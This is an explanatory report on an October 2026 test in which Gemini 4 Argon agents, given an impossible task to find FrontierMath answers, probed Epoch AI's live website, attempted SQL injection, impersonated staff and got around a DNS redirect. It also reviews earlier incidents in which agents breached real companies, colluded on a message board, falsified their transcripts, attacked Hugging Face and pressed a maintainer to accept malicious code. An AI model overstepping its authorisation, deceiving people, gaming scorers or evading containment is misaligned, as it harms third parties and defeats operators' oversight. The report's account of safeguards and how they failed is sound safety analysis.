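# How Gemini 4 Argon agents got around tightening restrictions in Trajectory Labs' October 2026 test

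## The model, the tester and the website

In late October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs asked about 40 AI agents, all running on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, to find the official answers to mathematics problems that do not exist, a task with no legitimate solution. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, the research institute whose benchmark the problems supposedly came from. Trajectory Labs then tightened the network controls on the agents in steps, and the agents kept getting around them until testing stopped on 2 November.

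An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser and a command line, so that it can act over many steps. Epoch AI's incident report on three events in October, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, found that the agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs also published a report on what the agents did, and the Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarises it in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026).

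### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety, lists Sami Jawhar of Trajectory Labs along with people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Epoch AI classes the October exercise as a third-party alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers and users intend or would accept. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is not the company that built the model. An agent with an easy, honest route to its goal will usually take it, and the tester learns little. The tester can therefore stage a task with no honest route, to see whether the agent reports failure or does something else.

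Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures the progress of AI. Its website carries data on AI models, data centres, chip sales and the companies involved. It also publishes benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. In November 2024 it introduced its best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, with several hundred original problems by professional mathematicians. The hardest would take a specialist days to solve. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check and that is nearly impossible to guess.

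Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems and their answers unpublished, because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without doing any mathematics. So an answer key exists, but outsiders have no legitimate way to get it. An agent told to find the "official" answer to a FrontierMath problem has an obvious place to look, even when the problem is made up.

### Gemini 4 Argon

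Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the first users were a select group of cyber defenders, who got it through Google's Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Google was holding back wider access until it had done more testing of safety and performance.

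Less than two weeks later, on 13 October, Google opened the model to consumers through its paid subscriptions, and to developers and enterprises through its API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model over the internet and receive its replies. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists the introductory price as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A token is a word or a piece of one. Trajectory Labs tested the model within about two weeks of its going on sale, when any developer could buy access to it.

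Defenders got the model first because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and a head start lets them repair some flaws before others can exploit them. Argon has considerable skill at this. Kovacs relayed Google's statement that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. When Google opened the model to the public, it also extended the Fairwind Program to hundreds of additional partners.

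Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's cyber ability more formally. It uses the "critical capability level", Google's term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections. The cybersecurity assessment starts from threat models, which describe who might do what damage and how. It also covers elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because weak elicitation would understate the danger. Outside testers did some of the work.

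### What Google's safeguards are aimed at

Google lists five kinds of mitigation for Argon: model training, safeguards that operate while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, "AI control", and trusted access. Which of these apply to an outside customer's agent depends on where its parts run.

The model runs on Google's computers. The loop and the tools usually run on the customer's. When an agent opens a web page, the model has sent back a piece of text asking for that page, the customer's software has fetched it, and the contents have gone back to the model as its next input. Google thus handles everything the model reads and writes, while the customer handles the connections to the outside world. (Google also offers some tools that run on its own side, such as web search, and for those the division is different.)

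Training affects every customer because it changes the model itself. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further with examples and feedback so that it declines some requests and takes care with others. This can reduce misuse, for example by teaching the model to refuse requests for malicious code. It can also teach an agent to stay within its authorisation when nobody has asked for anything malicious. However, training only makes these behaviours more likely, and they can fail under unusual instructions or over a very long run.

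"API safeguards" usually means the safeguards that operate while the model answers. They typically include separate, smaller models that read the request, the reply or both, and can stop the exchange. IT之家 reported that Trajectory Labs had the API protections switched on when it ran its agents in October.

Argon's misuse safeguards are aimed mainly at the user. Google evaluated their coverage, separately for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and their robustness against jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get a model past its restrictions. A jailbreak presupposes a person who wants something harmful, but the request in the Trajectory Labs test was for the answers to some mathematics problems, so it contained nothing for a filter to flag. A filter that reads replies might still catch an agent composing an attack that no one requested, since the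 attack looks much the same whoever wanted it.

Monitoring and account enforcement work more slowly. The developer reviews how customers use the model and can restrict or close their accounts, including those of API customers. Closing an account stops the agents that run under it, but treats their behaviour as the account holder's. This fits the case of a criminal who directs his agents to attack a hospital much better than that of a company whose agents have attacked something against its wishes.

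AI control is the layer that targets the agent. In safety research, the term means measures that should hold even if the model is working against them: monitoring its actions, blocking some, and holding others until a person approves them. Google describes its own version under the heading "Monitoring and Prevention". Control is strongest where one company owns both the model and the machines the agent acts on. With an API customer's agents, Google could inspect the text passing through its servers and stop replying, but it could not cut a network connection on the customer's side.

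The customer is responsible for containment, which means keeping an agent's actions within the systems its operator has authorised. Customers usually do this with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from outside systems. Trajectory Labs was the operator in the October test.

Trusted access, the last item on Google's list, loosens restrictions, unlike the other items. Through the Fairwind Program, Google gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of the model because looking for flaws requires help that Google would refuse to people it hasn't vetted. Trajectory Labs had the ordinary safeguards on, so this program does not explain what its agents did.

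Google's general policy makes the same distinction between the user's intentions and the model's. The *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, has one section on misuse and another on machine-learning research and misalignment. The misuse section covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The misalignment section covers other abilities, including "stealth and situational awareness", which is roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand the circumstances in which it is running. The misalignment part is also newer. Google published the first framework in May 2024, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

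Google's October report on Argon gave loss of control a chapter of its own, with an alignment assessment that covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. In the standard example, a program automatically grades the model's coding work, and the model edits that program instead of doing the work. Overreach means going beyond what the user has authorised. In its assessment of chemical and biological risks, Google also checked whether Argon could tell that it was being evaluated and was deliberately underperforming.

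An agent that attacks a website while doing an innocent errand falls partly under each half of this scheme. Its skill at attacking comes under the cybersecurity assessment, which assumes a malicious user, while its decision to attack comes under overreach. A developer could do careful work in both areas and still have weak protection against the combination, because the cyber filters are designed to catch bad requests and the alignment tests may not involve a real target on the open internet.

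### Names, addresses and proxies

The controls that Trajectory Labs applied were network controls, and an office telephone system is enough to explain them.

People use a website's name, but computers connect to it by a numerical network address. A lookup service called the domain name system, or DNS, finds the address for a given name, much as an employee who knows a pizzeria's name can find its phone number in the office directory.

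Now suppose the office manager changes the pizzeria's entry in the directory to the number of a telephone in the next room. Anyone who looks up the pizzeria will reach the next room instead. A DNS redirect works the same way. A tester can use one to send agents to a local copy of a website, hosted on the tester's own machines, when they ask for the real site by name. The redirect only affects callers who use the directory, so someone who already has the pizzeria's real number can still dial it.

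A stricter setup could route all of an environment's internet traffic through a network proxy, which acts as an intermediary. The proxy is a natural place to enforce a rule, as long as nothing in the environment can reach the internet without going through it.

The manager can give the receptionist a blocklist, which lists the numbers she must not connect, or an allowlist, which lists the only numbers she may connect. Only the blocklist lets through calls to numbers the manager never thought about. If the pizzeria has a second line, or if the employee has a friend who will ring the pizzeria for him and read back the menu, the blocklist fails until the manager finds out and adds another number.

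An allowlist would stop both calls, but it is harder to run. The manager has to work out in advance every number the staff need, and if he misses one, somebody can't do their work. He also has to be sure nobody on the list will forward a call to somebody who isn't.

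## May to September 2026: agents under test reach real systems

When Trajectory Labs started its agents in late October, testers already knew that an agent could get out of an exercise and into real systems. Agents had done so in the tests of at least three organisations since May. Earlier in October, the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on handling such incidents.

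The tests behind the main incidents were all versions of capture the flag, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, inside a computer system and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Developers use these tests to measure how well a new model can hack, because a model that can run an attack unaided could also run one for a criminal. The agents had therefore been told to hack something, but they ended up hacking systems other than their assigned targets.

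### Irregular's tests in May

Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers before release. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario that went wrong. The model played the assistant of a malicious employee who wanted sensitive data from his company's live production database. It had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular simulated the company on its own network, and the instructions gave the model the company's name and the target's internal addresses.

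The engineers had invented the name, but their usual check that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing company or website missed a little-known real domain. The overlap could cause harm only because models could reach the internet from the environment. In a handful of runs, a model targeted the real domain, although the addresses in its instructions pointed to the simulated one.

It is less clear why the internet was reachable. Irregular called the access unintentional, but also argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. OpenAI, whose models went through the same tests, blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the test systems had live access while the models' instructions described a simulation. In *Google's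 AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026), a source said that Irregular and the AI labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. If that is right, the arrangements between the companies were probably as much at fault as any one setting.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems this way, using methods that take little skill. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two it used login credentials it found in public software repositories.

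Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report of the break-ins. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had mistaken the three websites for part of the test and had stopped each time it realised that a site belonged to a real company. She said that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with the tester on changes to its procedures. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour misalignment, a term whose use was disputed again after the October test. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) quotes a statement saying that Google had not disclosed the matter earlier because "the model acted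 appropriately".

Adkins's defence is partly persuasive, because the model had instructions to break into a company of that name and guessing passwords is an ordinary way to do it. An agent's behaviour after it discovers its mistake is a fairer test of its alignment, and by Google's own account Gemini did the right thing. But Gemini stopped only after it was inside, and it kept trying passwords on a live system without establishing whose system it was. Adkins drew a lesson about models as well as test environments, saying the events "highlight the importance of training powerful AI models to act responsibly", as The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quoted her. Google did not identify the Gemini model, as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* noted, so the case can't serve as a baseline for Gemini 4 Argon.

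By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models, which Irregular attributed to the same issue. The first disclosure came on 30 July, seven weeks before Google's. Meta stressed that its case involved neither an escape from a sandbox nor a sophisticated attack. Irregular found that some of the developers' models had exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in), extracted credentials and reached a production database.

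Constantin saw the episode as a problem of supplier management, since one faulty test environment explains it better than four labs independently losing control of four models. Irregular likewise thought the models had not needed unusual skill, because the real domain lacked several common protections and most leading models would have found it easy to exploit. This account of the cause seems right, but the behaviour is still concerning, because models from four developers made the same kind of mistake in the same kind of environment, which is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them.

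The mistake was rare, though, happening in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of turns. It was hard to catch both because it was rare and because security monitors look for signs of an attack, which make up almost all of a hacking exercise's logs. To pick out an attack on a target outside the exercise, a monitor needs information about which targets belong to it.

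Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It promised more human review of what models do during tests and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised to recheck invented names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. It would publish a white paper on good practice, including standards for internet access. Irregular did not say whether the developers' own filters had been running during the May tests.

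### OpenAI's July tests and the attack on Hugging Face

According to Google, Gemini broke into real companies by mistake. In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally to measure their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Those agents knew that they were going beyond their task.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had the messages the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

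OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent a target program with a particular vulnerability, and the agent must exploit that vulnerability, and no other, to get the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken this way, so a large share of the agents had an impossible task. Nobody intended this, but it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

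About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But they all installed software from the same internal package repository, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Agents used it to leave one another messages and to reach the open internet. They later found a more convenient route to the internet through an outside customer's compromised sandbox.

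OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the repository, which agents were already using to pass messages. On 4 July agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the vulnerability behind the administrator access and replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart and began launching tens of thousands of agents. By the next day agents were leaving messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

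The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking anything, and another soon confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted those flags for full marks.

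The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. They built altered versions of the target programs that could be broken as intended, and they looked for ways to falsify their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, as some agents hoped to find data there that would show how the scorer operated.

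On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 had joined in. Early on 12 July a large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

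Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but they went along because it might help the board's work and because they were inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher suggested that training may have contributed, since the models had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings and might treat a message on the board as an instruction.

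The impossible tasks clearly mattered. An agent that can't solve its task looks everywhere for a way to cheat, which is how most of them found the board. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra told Dwarkesh that training had also made the agents very persistent, even when a task looked impossible. But impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents reached the board. Some agents there had tasks they could solve. And 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, but only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched were on the board, so most agents with an impossible task evidently never reached it.

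The evidence has unusual weaknesses. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made it look as though it had run a different command from the one it ran. The examples that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a better forgery would be harder to find. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warned that these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI set the dates and questions in scope and could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. The broad course of events is well supported, since it rests on the messages as well as the transcripts and fits Hugging Face's own timeline, but the finer claims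 about motive are less certain.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said it planned to respond to the incident by tightening network and access controls across its research systems, more strictly confining the programs that agents run, and regularly running automated attacks on its own defences. It also planned to monitor agents' chains of thought, change how it trains and audits models, and direct its incident response centrally.

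### The UK AI Security Institute's July tests

Two weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own evaluations had been acting against strangers on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this time they didn't need to get around anything to go online. It wanted them to be able to download tools, and it wanted the test to show what a capable human attacker could do. It also ran the models without their cyber classifiers, which it could do as a trusted tester.

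AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Across 122 runs by seven models, AISI counted 19 actions by agents on the live internet that went beyond the test. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. The difference between the models is large, but the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity that one agent had kept up.

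That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. Its instructions had not told it to deceive anyone.

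The attempt failed because the maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public opened the code, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's own discovery was also partly luck. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. That monitoring was there to protect AISI's systems, and AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

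Misconfigured tasks contributed here too. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended scope. AISI thought that near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to misbehave. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction that had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The evidence was mixed on whether the agents understood that the people were real.

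AISI's remedies dealt with most of these points. It began building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, which had lacked the controls used in its other evaluations. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also announced monitoring that could block an out-of-scope action as it happened, and extra checks that a task could be solved by the intended route. It planned an independent review by METR.

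### What the tests left open

Similar behaviour has also appeared outside hacking exercises. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit Transluce, describes records of apparent AI agents using a public web service since at least March to get around restrictions and widen their internet access. Three times, the agents tried to hack public data providers while working on ordinary requests for information, apparently without success.

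The three test incidents compare as follows.

| | Irregular, May | OpenAI, July | AISI, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main account | Irregular | Wijk and colleagues | AISI |
| Task | Steal data from a fictional company | Exploit a specified flaw in a program; 30–40% of tasks impossible | Solve a challenge on a simulated network; some prompts misconfigured |
| Provider's safeguards | Not stated | Cyber classifiers off for GPT-5.6 Sol; the main model was internal | Cyber classifiers off |
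| Internet access | On, unintentionally by Irregular's account | Restricted; agents found ways round the limits | On, deliberately |
| Extent | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations; Gemini entered three companies' systems | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Remedy announced | Recheck names, review more runs by hand, white paper | Network controls, confinement, monitoring, changes to training | Network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

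The classifiers were off in the two July tests because a filter that blocks hacking would also have blocked the exercise, and the testers would have learned about the filter instead of the model. As a result, neither test could show how the same agents would behave in the version customers buy.

Wijk and colleagues thought Sol's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the Hugging Face attack, although assessing this was outside their remit. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. AISI pointed out that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it had tested, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

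But these are judgements about what would have happened, and an attack can succeed even if it is detected. A cyber classifier might also miss much of what AISI's agents did. Opening an account and writing a friendly message to a software maintainer don't look like hacking unless their purpose is known. And an agent doing an ordinary task, like those in Transluce's records, may make hundreds of harmless requests before it tries anything a filter would recognise.

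A more direct test would use a model that anyone could buy, with its provider's ordinary safeguards on, and give it a task that was unrelated to hacking and could not be completed honestly.

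## Late October 2026: an impossible task and the attempts on the live website

Trajectory Labs ran a test of this kind in late October. Unlike the agents in the Irregular, OpenAI and AISI tests, its agents had no flag to capture and nobody to attack.

### The task and the prompt

The researchers wanted the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems, but no such answers exist. The figure of ten comes from Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, an Italian news report based on a BleepingComputer article. The report also says the agents could use Epoch AI's website to search for the answers. Visiting the site was therefore part of the task, and reading every public page on it would not have been wrong.

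The prompt also told the agents repeatedly to "NEVER" give up and "NEVER" stop, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. An agent's run normally ends when the model writes a final answer, such as "I could not find these problems", instead of calling another tool. The prompt discouraged that ending, which may account for some of what followed. But an agent could still have followed the prompt honestly by rereading public pages, or by writing to Epoch AI under its own name to ask whether the problems existed.

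Trajectory Labs stresses that it never told the agents to break into the website or impersonate anyone. It is less clear whether it told them not to. Neither IT之家 nor Punto Informatico mentions such an instruction, although a subheading in the Italian report says the agents ignored instructions. AISI had left out a similar warning in July because it seemed unnecessary. Arguably it should be, since a human research assistant doesn't need a rule against stealing passwords. But an explicit prohibition would have made the results easier to interpret, because an agent that broke it could hardly have misunderstood what its operator wanted.

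FrontierMath was a good choice of subject because a real problem can be just as hard to find as an invented one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article on how models did on the benchmark's hardest tier, reports that the tier had 48 problems at the time of GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of them and their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

An agent that found no trace of its problem could therefore assume that Epoch AI was keeping it private, rather than that it didn't exist.

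An agent could also have replied that the problem had no official answer yet, which is true of some problems under the FrontierMath name. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists FrontierMath Erdős, which was announced on 1 September 2026 and contains 68 problems that were still open in August.

### What an impossible task measures

The main advantage of an impossible task is that it makes cheating easy to recognise. Because the task has no honest solution, any apparent success must be a trick, a fabrication or a mistake, however capable the model is. When a task can be solved honestly, the tester has to go through a long record to see how the agent got the right answer.

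Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, used this method with chess. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts the experiment. Palisade told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, which it could do by editing the file that recorded the board position. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

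Cheating at chess against a computer harms nobody, and the models arguably treated the game as a puzzle. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), published about two weeks before the Trajectory Labs test, describes a task closer to everyday use. Vals AI asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. The assistants could read the live web, but Vals AI intercepted every message they sent and had simulated recipients reply.

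Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages over 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a private illness in the user's family and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks, starting with a claim that she was abroad. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a different model from Argon, so its behaviour isn't a baseline for the October test, but it shows that an assistant may lie to get past a check even when only £350 is at stake.

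Tests like these measure what a model does when it has no honest options left. They can't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because most of what people ask for is possible. But models do run out of honest options in practice, usually without anyone planning it. For example, a user might not know that the claim period has ended, or an operator might not know which tasks in a large batch have a solution, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July.

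The FrontierMath task was impossible in a stronger sense than the other two. A model could win at chess by cheating, and it might conceivably have got the £350 back with a good enough lie. But nobody had written answers to the ten problems, so even an agent with complete control of Epoch AI's systems would not have found them. An agent that broke in and found nothing might well have concluded that it needed to look somewhere even more private. The task could end only if the agent gave up, which the prompt told it not to do, or made up an answer.

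This makes the test useful for showing how far an agent will escalate, but also risky to run against a real organisation's website, particularly one whose owner had not agreed to take part.

### The first attempts

IT之家 gives the order of events and the length of one stage, but no clock times. The agents began by probing Epoch AI's live website, sending it requests to find out what was there and how it would respond. They were looking for administrators' login credentials and evaluation logs.

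Both were sensible things to look for, given the task. An administrator can usually see material that the public can't. An evaluation log records a model's attempt at a benchmark, and it often contains the question, the model's reply and the correct answer that a program used to mark it, which makes the logs the next best source for someone who can't get the answer key. The agents were evidently still pursuing the assignment, and had worked out where an organisation like Epoch AI would keep the answers.

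They also attempted SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website. Many sites retrieve their content from a database using commands written in a language called SQL. The attacker enters part of a command where the site expects ordinary data, such as a search term, and a badly built site will run it.

Injection is one of the oldest attacks on the web, so its use is better evidence of Argon's intent than of its skill. An agent that tries the address of an unlisted page might only be exploring, as a curious person might. An injection attempt is much harder to explain innocently, because its purpose is to make someone else's database do something its owner didn't intend.

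Google's safeguards for API customers did not prevent any of these attempts from reaching the site. They may have stopped others, but IT之家 gives no count of the requests that Google's filters refused, so it is unclear how much of the activity they caught.

### The agent hotline

Epoch AI noticed the unusual activity before Trajectory Labs told it anything. It responded by setting up what it called an "agent hotline", which the agents could use to send messages to its staff.

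The hotline let Epoch AI's staff learn more about what the agents were trying to do. Website owners who discover an intruder usually block it. A block might have ended this round sooner, but Epoch AI would have learned very little about the agents from it. The hotline also gave the agents a new, or at least a much more obvious, honest option, which was to ask whether the ten problems existed.

Over the next three hours the agents sent 487 messages. In some, an agent posed as a real member of Epoch AI's staff, and in others an agent claimed to be an engineer and asked for information about the benchmark. IT之家 does not say how many of the 487 were deceptive, so some may have been honest questions.

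The impersonation is in some ways more telling than the database attacks. A model might try an injection attack as a routine step, as a tester would, without much regard for whose site it is. An agent posing as a particular employee has to find out who works at Epoch AI, expect that the person reading its message would refuse a truthful request, and use the employee's name to mislead that person. The agents in AISI's July test had also invented identities, but they were doing a hacking exercise, where deception is at least a recognised technique, while looking up answers in mathematics doesn't call for any.

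It was also a rather poor deception, because Epoch AI had opened the hotline for AI agents and a message on it from a supposed colleague was suspicious from the start.

### Requests, messages and the number of agents

In the same three hours, the agents made 36,411 requests, or about 3.4 a second. They sent one message for roughly every 75 requests, or one every 22 seconds.

The number of requests is less alarming than it sounds, because a person who opens a single page can set off dozens. The browser sends the web server a separate request for each image and script. A rate of 3.4 requests a second is not an attempt to overwhelm a website, and Epoch AI's ordinary visitors may well produce more.

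The figure of 36,411 requests is best read as a measure of how busy the agents were in the three hours after the hotline opened, not as a count of attacks. IT之家 reports that the requests went to an interface researchers had set up beforehand, but doesn't explain what the interface did. If agents used it to check for replies from the hotline, much of the traffic could have been harmless. On the other hand, the count starts when the hotline opened, so it leaves out the earlier probing that had alerted Epoch AI.

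How active each agent was depends on how many there were, and the press accounts differ. Punto Informatico reports that the researchers used 80 agents. IT之家, citing Trajectory Labs' report, says about 40 began probing the website. The two figures are consistent if Trajectory Labs ran 80 agents and about half of them probed the site. This is the most natural reading, but neither account states it, and Punto Informatico attributes the misconduct to the 80 as a group.

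The figure of 80 may also be the total for the whole test, including the later rounds, with only about 40 agents in the first. This matters for judging the model, because if all 80 were in the first round, half of them stayed away from the site's defences under the same prompt and pressure, but if only about 40 were, perhaps none did.

The averages for each agent are as follows.

| | 40 agents | 80 agents |
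| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per agent | about 910 | about 455 |
| Average time between an agent's requests | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Messages per agent | about 12 | about 6 |

The figures for 40 agents are probably more accurate, because they are correct under either reading as long as the agents that probed the site also sent the later traffic. The figures for 80 are correct only if all 80 agents were active on the interface during those three hours.

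Either pace is plausible for an agent that reads a page, reasons about it and then requests another. But an agent with a command line can also write a short program that sends hundreds of requests in a minute. A few agents doing this could have sent most of the requests while the others sent very few, and an average would not show this.

Even if half the agents did probe the site, that wouldn't mean Argon has a 50% chance of misbehaving under such a prompt, because the agents may not have acted independently. They began passing messages to one another at some point in the test, and if they were already doing so in the first round, one agent's idea could have spread to many. The estimate would also have to account for what the other agents did. Some may have reported that the problems didn't exist, which would count in the model's favour, while others may have made up answers.

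### What the agents achieved

The agents did not get what they were after. Epoch AI found that they accessed no private data in any of the three October events it examined, including this one. The false identities therefore failed too, at least in that they did not persuade anyone to hand over unpublished problems or logs.

Epoch AI is well placed to know this because it controls the servers and can check its own records. Like any organisation that has been attacked, it also has a reason to reassure people, but it chose to publish an account of the incident, and neither press report contradicts it on this point. The finding does not mean that every attempt failed, since an agent might discover a weakness in a site without reaching anything private, though neither account describes that happening in this round.

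Trajectory Labs, which set up the agents and paid for their access, identified them as Gemini 4 Argon. It has no obvious reason to get this wrong. According to Geekweek, Epoch AI pointed out that it had not independently verified which models were involved. A website's owner can see what a visitor requests, but can't reliably tell from the requests which model made them.

Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the unauthorised attacks the next morning. It is unclear when Trajectory Labs first noticed them, but its agents stayed active for at least three hours after the target had noticed them and opened a channel to talk to them. Any monitoring Trajectory Labs had in place during that time did not lead it to stop the agents. The two organisations then agreed to end testing against the live website and continue with a local copy.

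## Late October to 2 November: each new control and how it failed

The agents could attack a local copy of Epoch AI's website without affecting Epoch AI, because any damage would be limited to machines that Trajectory Labs ran. The researchers could follow an attack in both the agents' records and the copy's logs, and they could alter the copy to suit the experiment.

### The local copy and the DNS redirect

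Trajectory Labs still needed agents looking for Epoch AI to reach the copy, so it used a DNS redirect, which is common in software testing. This usually works because an ordinary program connects to whatever address the DNS lookup returns.

This control works only on agents that find the site by looking up its name and either mistake the copy for the real site or don't mind the difference. According to IT之家, some agents realised that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly, which put them back on Epoch AI's live infrastructure.

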